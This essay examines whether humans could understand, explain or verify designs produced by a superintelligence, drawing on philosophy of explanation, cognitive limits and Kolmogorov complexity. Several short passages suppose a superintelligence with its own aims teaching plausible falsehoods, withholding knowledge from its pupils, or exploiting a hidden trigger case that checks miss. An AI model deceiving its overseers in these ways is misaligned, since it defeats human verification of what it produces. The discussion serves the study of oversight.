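# Could people understand and check what a superintelligence designs?

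## What would it mean to understand a superintelligence's design?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including design. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good considered an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass human intellect and help to design still more capable machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as cognitive performance far above the human level in all domains. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that both definitions compare the machine with people on familiar abilities such as reasoning and planning. A machine could meet either definition whether or not people could understand what it designs.

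The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, says that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within about ten years. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. Such a consensus would require, among other things, a way to tell whether a superintelligence's designs are safe to use.

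A design is anything a designer hands over for others to use. A mathematical proof counts, because other mathematicians build on the result. One example is the proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The layout of a computer chip is also a design, and so is a plan for stopping an epidemic that lists who does what and when. These designs fail in different ways. A proof fails if a single step does not follow. A chip can overheat even if its logic is flawless. A plan can look sound and still go wrong because of how people react to it, and often nobody can try it out first.

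### Using, checking, explaining and rebuilding

Understanding a bicycle can mean being able to ride it, confirm that it is safe to ride, explain why it stays upright, or build a different one that also works. A person can have some of these abilities without the others.

The most common way to understand a bicycle is to know how to ride it. A practised rider knows how far to lean into a bend and expects the brakes to be weaker in the rain. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, count this as a kind of understanding. On their account, a device is intelligible to a person who can foresee the typical results of operating it without operating it. An MRI scanner is intelligible to a radiologist, who can predict how a change in its magnetic fields or radio pulses will change the image, but not to most patients. A rider can meet this standard without knowing why a moving bicycle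 stays upright.

Checking, or verification, means establishing that a design has a stated property, with or without knowing why it has it. An inspector can check a bicycle's brakes by riding at 25 kilometres an hour, braking, and measuring the distance. The inspector needs a specification, an exact statement of the property, such as that the bicycle stops within six metres from that speed on a dry, level road. A bicycle that passes may still have a cracked frame or skid on a wet road, because the specification covers neither. De Jong and De Haro distinguish between a device's direct aim, such as producing images of a certain resolution, and the ultimate aim people want it to serve, such as better diagnosis. The direct aim often only approximates the ultimate one, so a device can pass every check against its direct aim and still fail to serve its ultimate aim.

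Medicine has long relied on treatments that doctors could check but not fully explain. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) notes that doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully knowing how they work, and still prescribe lithium that way. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug used for over 70 years whose mechanism is still partly unclear. Checking and understanding are more sharply separated in mathematics, where a proof checker, a small program that mechanically tests every step of a formal proof, can establish that a proof is correct even if no person understands it. Heidari and Mohseni therefore distinguish "verified" findings from "understood" ones. They add that a mathematician who works through a proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds without learning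 why.

A faithful explanation of a design matches what the design does and how it does it, and does not merely sound right. For example, a riderless bicycle that rolls fast enough can correct its own wobbles. The usual explanations are that the spinning wheels act as gyroscopes, and that the front wheel touches the ground slightly behind the steering axis, so that it trails like the castor on a shopping trolley. Both effects are real, but neither is necessary or sufficient for balance, so the gyroscope explanation sounds right without being faithful. Researchers at Cornell University, the University of Wisconsin-Stout and Delft University of Technology designed a bicycle with neither feature and showed that it would still balance itself.

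People are poor judges of whether they have such an explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then to write out step by step how four of them work. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. They overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as capital cities or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be partly because people mistake knowing how to operate a thing for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how radio waves work.

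A fluent explanation from an AI system could encourage the same illusion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can generate persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they actually reached their conclusions. It proposes testing whether scientists taught by the AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. The result would not depend on how convincing the explanation feels.

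Someone who can pass a test like that is close to being able to change or rebuild the design. The researchers who designed the unusual bicycle had reduced the problem to two point masses and the geometry of the steering. That left nine quantities, few enough for them to analyse how the bicycle's stability depends on each. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply a similar standard to chemistry. They argue that if a computer found the best material yet for storing energy, the discovery would not amount to understanding unless chemists could apply its principles in other contexts without computation. Fully understanding a design means being able to say why it works, predict what a change would do, and rebuild or adapt it.

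Nobody takes in a large design all at once, so people divide it into modules, parts that someone can study alone. Each module has an interface, the limited set of ways it affects the rest of the design. A bicycle's brake is a module whose interface is roughly the pull on the cable and the grip of the pads on the rim. A mechanic who knows those two things can replace the brake without knowing anything about the gears. But even a machine with clearly separated modules can have an important property that belongs to none of them. A bicycle's balance, for example, depends on where the mass sits and on the angles of the steering together, so a mechanic can't remove it and study it alone.

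The knowledge can also be spread across many people. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a community can understand something no single member fully grasps, provided its members share the understanding and can check and contest it. Modern engineering usually works this way. Relying on an expert is tolerable because a person understands the subject and others can question that person. If only the AI that produced a design understood it, there would be no such person to rely on.

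### Superhuman chess and the endgame tables

People who think about superintelligence disagree on how common such designs would be. In *davidmanheim's shortform*, a series of short posts on the web forum LessWrong, the researcher David Manheim suggested that other fields may be like chess. Programs such as AlphaZero play far better than any person, yet a spectator can mostly follow their games because superhuman chess is still chess. Some designs even have to make sense to people to work. A city that its residents couldn't make sense of would be a bad city, so a superintelligent planner would presumably still produce efficient underground lines and walkable streets. Manheim was less sure about other fields and left open whether some creations are entirely beyond the reach of human minds.

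The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that "mostly" conceals important exceptions. Endgame databases list the best move in every position with only a few pieces left on the board, and computers compile them by checking every possible continuation. Some wins take 50 moves. Gwern argued that when people feel they understand such a sequence, the feeling is largely an illusion, because the moves depend on the whole tree of possibilities. They have no small, self-contained reason behind them, according to Gwern, and perhaps no intelligence, however great, could find one.

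Gwern's other objection is more about engineering. In practice, chess is always played on a particular board or in a particular program. A superhuman player of a chess program might enter a series of odd inputs that overflow the computer's memory and win the game before the opponent has made a move. That player would no longer be following the shared rules that let people understand AlphaZero's games.

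Manheim answered the point about endgames by separating search from insight. Endgame databases come from exhaustive search, where greater intelligence gives little advantage. Even a superintelligence could not exhaustively search the vast space of possible viruses or the still larger space of possible nanomachines. Its discoveries there would have to come from something more like the insight behind move 37, a move by the program AlphaGo that startled Go experts in 2016. Manheim did not know whether that move was beyond human understanding or only required experts to revise their picture of the game.

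Objects without a short explanation certainly exist, but most of them may be irrelevant to a designer who cannot find them. The dispute is therefore about whether there are important problems whose best solutions depend on insights that a superintelligence can have and people cannot share. Manheim thought that manipulating people and reversing ageing might be two such problems.

Chess is a less reassuring example than Manheim's opening suggests. Carter reports that the top engines often play in a way too far beyond human skill for people to understand fully. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) says people trust such a move because the engine wins. A spectator can see afterwards that a sacrifice worked, but few could say beforehand why it was better than the alternatives, and none could play that way unaided. In terms of the bicycle example, chess players have learned to use the engines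 and have checked them thoroughly, but they can explain only some of the moves and could produce even fewer themselves.

Another participant in the exchange made the most hopeful argument. A person from the sixteenth century, who knew guns but not Newton's physics, could probably come to understand a nuclear bomb if somebody taught them. An invention can therefore be a complete surprise and still be something people can understand, and the same is probably true of an anti-ageing cure. The commenter added that a day's visit to a nuclear plant would not be enough. The visitor would need textbooks that broke down each important concept, and the AI would have to be willing to explain. The ability to learn would also not help anyone in a conflict, since the outcome of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the modern United States does not depend on whether the British could eventually have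 learned physics.

Manheim objected that the argument assumes its conclusion by supposing that the cure would be explainable in human terms, when it might look more like a random set of actions that happen to produce the result. The objection seems right, though limited. People invented the nuclear bomb, so the example shows that people can teach one another what people have worked out. It is weaker evidence that they could understand a nonhuman designer's work. But it does show that people can be astonished by an invention and still be able to learn how it works.

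Pierucci and colleagues separate the same two possibilities. An AI may generate ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can understand once they see them. It may also rely on distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They treat whether today's language models contain such distinctions as an empirical question. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, is more confident that machines will use concepts that people may never grasp, and gives an example from particle physics, where neural networks identify short-lived particles called top quarks better than traditional methods do. Physicists can extract a few simple measurable quantities from such a network, but the network always outperforms them, and Schwartz thinks the important part is what those quantities miss. The example shows how a simple account can accurately describe most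 of what a design does yet omit what makes it better than other designs, though it does not prove that the omitted part is beyond explanation.

### What trust can rest on

If people cannot follow a design, they have to trust it for some other reason, such as a record of success, tests, a formal proof that the design meets its specification, or confidence in the designer. A record of success is enough for chess engines because they have played enormous numbers of games, each game has a clear result, and a loss harms nobody. A new pathogen-resistant crop or a plan for running a power grid has no such record at the start, and its most serious failure may happen only once, years later.

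There is already pressure to go ahead without understanding. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that institutions are starting to hand judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, and that a system can become indispensable just by being right often enough. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) says that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise, verify and prove wrong, but it also accepts that insisting on human understanding might just slow discovery down. Schwartz doubts that people should expect explanations at all.

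Heidari and Mohseni take a middle position. They would let doctors use a treatment that trials have shown to work before anyone can explain it, and would first try to explain the findings whose failure would be most harmful or hardest to reverse. They do not think a good record is enough, because an accurate AI may become inaccurate in a new domain or may not pursue human ends. Detecting either problem requires a check that does not rest wholly on the AI systems being examined. Until there is some independent way to confirm those systems' reliability and aims, the check needs people who understand the findings. The same problem arises if a superintelligence teaches people how its inventions work. If it had aims of its own, it could teach them something plausible but false, and they would need some way to detect that.

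Whether people could safely use what a superintelligence designs therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Is there an explanation of the design short enough for a person to understand? Does the design have parts that people can study one at a time? If the answer to both is no, can people still check that it is safe?

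## Is there a limit to what human minds can understand?

Even a short explanation is no use to someone who cannot form the ideas in it. A chimpanzee, for example, will never understand quantum theory. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond people in the same way, and a superintelligence's designs might depend on those parts. Others think that people can understand anything that any mind can, given enough time and memory.

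### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejects Rees's suggestion. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his reply, which considers two things Rees could mean by the "capacity" of a brain. If Rees means speed and memory, Deutsch answers that computers can supply whatever the brain lacks, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means some deeper inability, Deutsch thinks the claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He thinks people can explain anything that can be explained. He calls a mind with this ability a universal explainer, and guesses that any true AI would be one too.

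Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (a machine that thinks as generally as people do) can. The machine might be faster or have more memory, but technology can equalise both.

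Mathematicians have proved that one computer can imitate any other, given unlimited memory. A participant in the online discussion objects that people don't have unlimited memory and cannot wipe and reload their brains as they would a computer. Another replies that people can always make more memory when they need it. That seems right about storage, since a library can keep growing. But the argument also assumes that carrying out a computation on paper is a way of understanding it.

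### Following steps without grasping them

A person can work through a program's instructions without any insight, intuition or ingenuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains. Someone with enough paper and time could therefore carry out any computation that a computer can, but might learn nothing from it. Suppose a chess program needs a billion multiplications to choose a move. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would finish in about 32 years. They would have an excellent move but no idea why it was excellent. If one pawn stood a square further forward, they would have to repeat the whole calculation to choose a move.

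One participant in the online discussion makes the same point. In kindergarten, the participant could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the logic of true and false that computers use, but would not have known what the symbols were for or been able to work out a forgotten rule again. People can also understand things without computing them. Anyone who sees why the product of two odd numbers is always odd knows that this holds for two enormous odd numbers without multiplying them.

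Pierucci and colleagues think AI may one day produce mathematics that people can verify but barely understand.

Perhaps the understanding would belong to the person and the paper together, but that would not help the person much. The participant who described kindergarten thinks that hardware added slowly to the brain, and working as part of it, might let a future self understand anything. That future self still could not explain it all to the present one. Deutsch may be right about people with enhanced brains, but people without them would still have to decide whether to use a design they could not follow.

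Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, and holds that every thinking being must create them in fundamentally the same way. In the book he says that other levels of universality are conceivable, but tentatively assumes there are none. His case for unlimited understanding therefore rests on a conjecture about explanation that the theorem about computers does not establish. The long record of successful science supports the conjecture, but that record could not include anything people were unable to think of.

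The conjecture also raises a question about differences between people. In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, another online discussion, one participant says that people can fully grasp any concept that fits in their working memory, and that a pen or a laptop solves the problem for larger ones. Another asks whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If it is not, at what score does it become true, and why would ten points fewer not be enough? Deutsch thinks universality arrived in humans in a single jump, so he could answer that everyone has it and some people just need longer. But nobody has unlimited time, so how long understanding takes would then matter a great deal.

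### Concepts that a mind cannot form

Rats cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) expects people to have similar limits. The genes that let people grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and Chomsky sees no reason why the mind should be different. He has long distinguished problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. Mysteries are relative to a species, so another kind of intelligence might easily understand something that is a mystery to humans.

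Chomsky also answers Deutsch directly. Even if the search for better explanations can go on for ever, it may never reach some of them, just as English contains infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

This shows that endless progress is compatible with a limit, but not that people have a limit that matters. A computer's circuits also have a fixed structure, and that structure lets it run any program. People can also write things down and build instruments, which rats cannot. Chomsky accepts that people sometimes use instruments to match the navigation of ants and bees, which they could never do unaided.

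In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defines the supposed limit as cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. A mind may still notice that something needs explaining when it is closed to the explanation. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would permanently puzzle it.

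McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. When people examine their own experiences, they do not learn how those experiences depend on the brain. A complete theory would also have to explain what echolocation is like for a bat, and people seem unable to form that concept. He admits that the possibility of closure does not establish it, and that a long history of failure suggests closure but does not prove it. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond human reach, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong. A problem that no one has solved so far may therefore still be solvable with a better idea.

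Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with having a true theory that never makes intuitive sense. Their example of the second is quantum mechanics. Hardly anyone can picture a particle in two places at once, but physicists can use the equations to describe accurately how particles behave. Similarly, Chomsky recounts that Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, but his theory of gravity still worked.

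Engineers could do a good deal with the equations behind a superintelligence's design, even if those equations never felt natural to them. They could predict what a change would do, and perhaps adapt the design to another purpose. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn has failed to establish a limit to human minds, not that there is none. Newton's law of gravitation also fits on a single line, and a theory that filled a thousand volumes would be harder to use, even if every equation in it were familiar.

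### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence would make some decisions that nobody could understand. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. By this standard, nobody understands a steel bridge either, since a 100% accurate account would have to include every tiny flaw in every beam. Engineers use simpler accounts that leave out whatever does not affect whether the bridge stands.

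Yampolskiy does argue for part of his conclusion. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts omits 98 others that might have changed the decision. One that lists every weight is just a copy of the network. So people may have to choose between a simple explanation and an exact one. Yampolskiy adds that some objects have no description shorter than themselves, though useful designs need not be among them.

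Yampolskiy then treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it is correct. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some proofs are too long for anyone to work through, so he is right that some explanations of this kind would be too. He also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. He pairs each decision with a mathematical statement to argue that some decisions are unexplainable, but he concedes that the pairing need not preserve what the decision is about. Engineers could still explain a bridge even if somebody paired the decision to build it with an unprovable statement about numbers.

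The claim that the human mind is too weak to understand a superintelligence's designs is mostly an assumption. Yampolskiy compares people to young children who are told that a stork brings babies. He says the gap between a superintelligence and an adult is at least as large as the gap between an adult and a child. He also predicts that people won't be able to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and does not measure how difficult a concept is. Nearly all children also come to understand where babies come from as they grow up.

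An AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy thinks people should discourage this, since the AI would sometimes pass over the best decision. The strength of that objection depends on how much people would lose. For example, a slightly heavier bridge that engineers understand may well be a better choice than a lighter one that nobody understands.

Yampolskiy's view is close to Deutsch's. He accepts that, in theory and given infinite time, people belong to the same class of computers as a machine with room for a trillion items in short-term memory. But he says the machine would seem to have infinite memory to people, who can hold about seven items. He expects this gap to remain too large in practice, while Deutsch expects technology to close it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much time and memory understanding would take.

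### The cost of understanding a large design

The figure of seven comes from the psychologist George Miller, who noted in 1956 that people can usually repeat about seven unrelated digits or words after hearing them once. Another psychologist, Nelson Cowan, argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people cannot silently rehearse the items or group them. Both were counting chunks, meaning anything a person remembers as a single unit.

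People can learn to get round the limit because a chunk can contain a lot. Few people could repeat the twelve digits 101000100111 after hearing them once. But someone who has learned to read each group of three as a single digit (101 as 5, 000 as 0, 100 as 4 and 111 as 7) only has to remember 5047. Miller described a researcher who practised codes like this until he could repeat 40 ones and zeros.

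Chess masters rely on chunks too. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master could put most of the pieces back correctly, but did no better than a beginner when the pieces had been arranged at random.

Chunking therefore works only where there are patterns and people have had time to learn them. A design with many regularities would become easier to understand as engineers studied it, while one without them might stay as hard as the random chessboard. Paper can store any number of facts, but readers can recall only a few chunks at a time. If understanding an idea required holding 50 unrelated facts in mind at once, writing them down wouldn't be enough until somebody found a way to group them.

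Reading also takes time, even when every line is clear. SmartBear, which makes code-review tools, advises reviewers to read no more than 500 lines of code an hour, partly based on a study at Cisco Systems. At that rate, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read a million-line program. Careful reading is tiring, and someone who could manage only four hours a day would need about two years. A team of ten, each reading four hours a day, could finish in ten weeks.

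But each member of the team would have read only a tenth of the program, and many faults come from the way distant parts affect each other. If the program has 2,000 pieces of 500 lines each, there are almost two million pairs of pieces. Spending ten minutes on each pair would take about 333,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for the whole team. A program twice as long would take twice as long to read but have about four times as many pairs. Programmers avoid most of this work by keeping most pieces from affecting one another.

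The speed of the designer also matters. If a superintelligence wrote a million lines a day, 250 people would have to read for eight hours every day to keep up. They could have other computers do the reading, as Deutsch's argument suggests, but they would then be relying on those computers to report their findings correctly.

### Teaching a person from the sixteenth century

A person from the sixteenth century could plausibly learn how a nuclear bomb works. Most people then could not read, and many could do only the simplest sums. The human brain has hardly changed since, so the difference between them and people today must come almost entirely from what people learn. A newborn now knows no more physics than a newborn did in 1500, but in some 25 years a few of today's newborns will be nuclear physicists. An adult from 1500 would start late and might learn more slowly. Someone could test how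 much that matters by paying for adults who have never been to school to study up to university level.

The central idea of the bomb is also short. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Anyone who knows the story about doubling grains of wheat across a chessboard can see why the reaction grows so quickly. The pupil would spend most of the years learning background that a teacher can supply, such as algebra and the structure of atoms.

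The order of the lessons matters too. The participant in the online discussion who described kindergarten could not have explained to a kindergartner what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for semiconductors, but an early high school student could probably have followed the explanation with some extra effort.

It is unclear whether people could understand a design if the background took longer than a lifetime to learn. Suppose a superintelligence did the equivalent of a thousand years of research. If people could learn the results in 20 years, some would. If it took 100 years, nobody could learn everything, and a group could share the work only if its members could study the parts separately. Learning usually takes much less time than discovery. Newton and Gottfried Leibniz spent years developing the calculus that students now learn in months, partly because later mathematicians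 found clearer ways to present it. But learning could still take longer than a human lifetime, especially if discovery speeds up and people do not learn any faster.

The sixteenth-century pupil also has a willing and honest teacher, which a superintelligence might not be. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes making teaching a central goal of AI systems that do science, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations. If a superintelligence's pupils measurably improved, that would be good evidence that humans could understand the subject. If they did not, people would still have to find out whether the subject was too hard for the pupils or the teacher was withholding something.

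## When does a design have a short explanation?

Some designs are easier to learn because a few words describe everything they do. Suppose a panel has 20 switches and one lamp. The switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and a patient person could test the lamp at every one. If the lamp lights exactly when more than half the switches are on, one sentence describes every setting. If there is no pattern, the only complete description is a list of all 1,048,576 results.

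Kolmogorov complexity, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in the 1960s, measures this difference. An object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because programs much shorter than that can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible records. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, and the translator's length is the same for every program.

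No general method can calculate an object's Kolmogorov complexity. People can show that a design has a short description by finding a short program that produces it, but they can hardly ever be certain that it has none, even after years of searching.

### Why almost no function fits in ten pages

A full list of whether the lamp is on or off at each setting takes one bit per setting, or 1,048,576 bits. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, so the full list takes 44 pages, and ten pages hold about 240,000 bits. Each text can describe at most one way for the lamp to behave. There are 2^1,048,576 ways for it to behave but fewer than 2^240,001 texts of up to ten pages, so less than one in 2^808,000 of the behaviors can be described in ten pages. Even with 40 pages, only a tiny share could be described.

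Yampolskiy's point that some objects have no description shorter than themselves rests on this kind of counting. To show that a superintelligence would make unexplainable decisions, he also needs a reason to think that decisions worth making are among those objects. Almost every possible string of letters is likewise gibberish, but books are readable because their authors don't choose letters at random.

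Designers do not choose at random either. They work towards a purpose that somebody can usually state, they reuse parts, and they rely on physical laws that are the same everywhere. This makes a design easier to describe, but it doesn't guarantee a short description, since a useful design may need a lot of arbitrary detail. A telephone directory is useful only if it has the right number beside every name, and a drug tailored to one patient may depend on thousands of peculiarities in that patient's genes. We cannot tell by counting whether a superintelligence's designs would be more like the directory or the lamp that follows the majority of its switches.

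The number of states a system can be in is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A row of 300 light switches has more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a child can understand it because every switch works the same way. This weakens another of Yampolskiy's arguments, that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so nobody could fully understand a mind that has many more.

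### Two theorems about explaining AI

In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), the computer scientist Shrisha Rao uses Kolmogorov complexity to study how well a simple explanation can match a complicated AI system. He treats the system as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some limit on what people can handle. His main theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different output for at least one input. The proof is that if the explanation matched the system on every input, its program would also be a program for the system, so the system would be just as simple.

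Rao's conclusion that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once goes further than the theorem, because a single wrong output may well be negligible. Suppose the lamp follows the majority of its switches except at one secret setting. The one-sentence explanation is then wrong at one of 1,048,576 settings. Hardly anyone will ever notice if the switches move at random, but the error could be disastrous if an enemy who knows the secret can set them. Rao defines both an average error and a worst-case error, and the worst case is often the one that matters when safety depends on the design.

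Rao also overstates how badly explanations of random functions must fail. He claims that for a typical random yes-or-no function, any explanation more than slightly shorter than the full list of answers would be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list 60% of the answers and guess "no" for the rest. About half of those guesses would be right, so it would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The paper's calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the list, or just under eight pages for the lamp.

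Rao's results on smooth functions, whose output changes gradually as the inputs change, are more useful. One way to describe such a function is to divide the range of each input into steps and record the output for each combination in a table. With ten steps per input, a function of one input needs ten entries, a function of three needs a thousand, and a function of 20 needs 10^20. The table can be much smaller if the inputs that occur in practice vary in only a few ways. In Rao's example, each data point has 1,000 measurements, but nearly all the points lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the table grows as if there were only ten inputs. A function with a simple rule, such as "add up all the inputs", can be described by stating the rule, without a table.

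Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short enough for people to understand and completely faithful. By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed computer program could use the explanation to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every output the system might give. This is far stricter than requiring an explanation to match what a design does and how it does it.

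They measure performance by surprise. If a system gives the right answer with probability 1/8, the surprise is three bits, and if the probability is 1/1,024, it is ten bits. Leaving out some small corrections, their theorem is:

surprise at the right answer + length of the explanation ≥ Kolmogorov complexity of the right answer, given the question

The proof turns an explanation into a program. A computer that has a completely faithful explanation can work out how likely each answer is. It can then give short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones, so that the code for the right answer is about as long as the surprise. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the right answer, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose the right response to a request is one particular file of a million bits that has no shorter description.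 Any completely faithful explanation of a system that reliably produces the file must then be at least about a million bits long.

The theorem is correct, but it restricts explanations less than it seems to. If a system is meant to output a million random coin tosses, each output almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. But the surprise is also a million bits, so the theorem sets no minimum length for the explanation, and "toss a fair coin a million times" is enough. Suzuki and Wang recognise that this sort of randomness sets no minimum. Their bound sets a meaningful one only when the right answers contain detail that is hard to compress and not a matter of chance.

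The bound also never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant, because an answer can always be described by quoting it. If a chatbot replies with a page of text, the theorem cannot require an explanation much longer than a page, however large the chatbot is. Suzuki and Wang do show that a list of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is useless as an explanation. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would take in about 4 billion bits a year, and would need four years to read a model with a billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The record for reciting π from memory is 70,000 digits, which is about 233,000 bits, or slightly less than ten pages. But these figures do not rule out a description of the model that is shorter than its parameter list.

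The weakest assumption is that an explanation must reproduce everything. A complete explanation of a large city's telephone directory would have to include every number, so it would be too long to remember. But anyone who knows that the directory lists names alphabetically, each with its number beside it, understands the directory. Suzuki and Wang themselves conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete explanations and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. That is good advice even for systems their theorem doesn't cover.

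### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A short description can be completely accurate without helping people understand the design. The endgame databases that Gwern gave as an example of designs nobody can understand fill terabytes, but a program of a page or two can generate them from the rules of chess. The program lists every position with a few pieces left and marks the ones that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every available move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

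The databases are therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure. A person could learn the procedure in an afternoon and correctly explain why every entry is there, but would still have to carry out the calculation to say why one king move wins in 50 moves and another only draws. Gwern compared that question to asking why the billionth digit of π is what it is.

Chess players have a better kind of explanation for some endings. When a lone king chases a pawn, a player can imagine a square with one side running from the pawn to the far end of the board. If the king can step inside the square, it will usually catch the pawn. This rule is short, takes a few seconds to apply, and covers many positions. Nobody can prove that there are no similar rules for the 50-move wins, but players have had the databases for decades and the longest wins still look arbitrary.

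Proofs are a more extreme example. Suppose a theorem T has a proof from a given set of axioms. A computer can generate every string of symbols in order of length, test each one with a proof checker, and stop at the first proof of T. The instruction "search for the first proof of T" therefore describes a complete proof, and it is hardly longer than T. Every provable theorem has a proof with a description this short, including theorems whose shortest proofs would fill a library. But if the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, the computer may have to test about 2^1,000 strings, which is more than any physical computer could test.

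A short program can also play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would take longer than the lifetime of the stars to choose its first move. This undermines Rao's assumption that greater capability must eventually mean greater Kolmogorov complexity, because a very simple system can be extremely capable if it has unlimited time. Real systems have limited time, and much of their complexity may consist of shortcuts. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem ignores running time too.

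### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth to measure how much computation it takes to produce an object from a short description. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his first tentative definition, the time that the object's shortest program takes to produce it, followed by one that also allows programs a few bits longer. The change matters because a slightly longer program might run far faster, in which case the object would not need much computation.

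Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a more exact definition with two numbers, *d* for time and *s* for waste. An object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than *d* steps could be at least *s* bits shorter. For example, a program that prints the endgame databases directly would run comparatively quickly, but it would be trillions of bits longer than necessary. Bennett thinks of programs as possible explanations of an object, and of the wasted bits as assumptions made up to fit the facts.

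Very orderly and very disorderly objects are both shallow, meaning that their shortest programs produce them quickly. A short program prints a million ones almost at once. A record of coin tosses needs a long program, but that program only has to copy the record out. The digits of π lie between these extremes. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) points out that they have a short program, but that it needs an appreciable amount of time to calculate them.

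People can use an explanation only if it is short enough to read and quick enough to apply. The endgame databases need no calculation to use, but they are too long for anyone to read. The program that generates them can be read in minutes, but nobody could carry it out by hand. The square rule for pawns meets both conditions. Teachers often make explanations longer to save their pupils work. Similarly, a proof is usually much longer than its theorem, but reading it saves people from having to find it themselves.

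A design can be hard to understand even if it is neither complex nor deep. The chemical formula of a drug may fit on one line, so a program can print it instantly, and the formula is therefore neither. But it is hard to explain why that molecule cures the disease when a slightly different one does nothing. A chess move also takes only a few characters to write down, and it can be just as hard to explain why the move is good. To understand such a design, people need an argument that connects it to what it achieves, and that argument may be long or deep even when the design is tiny.

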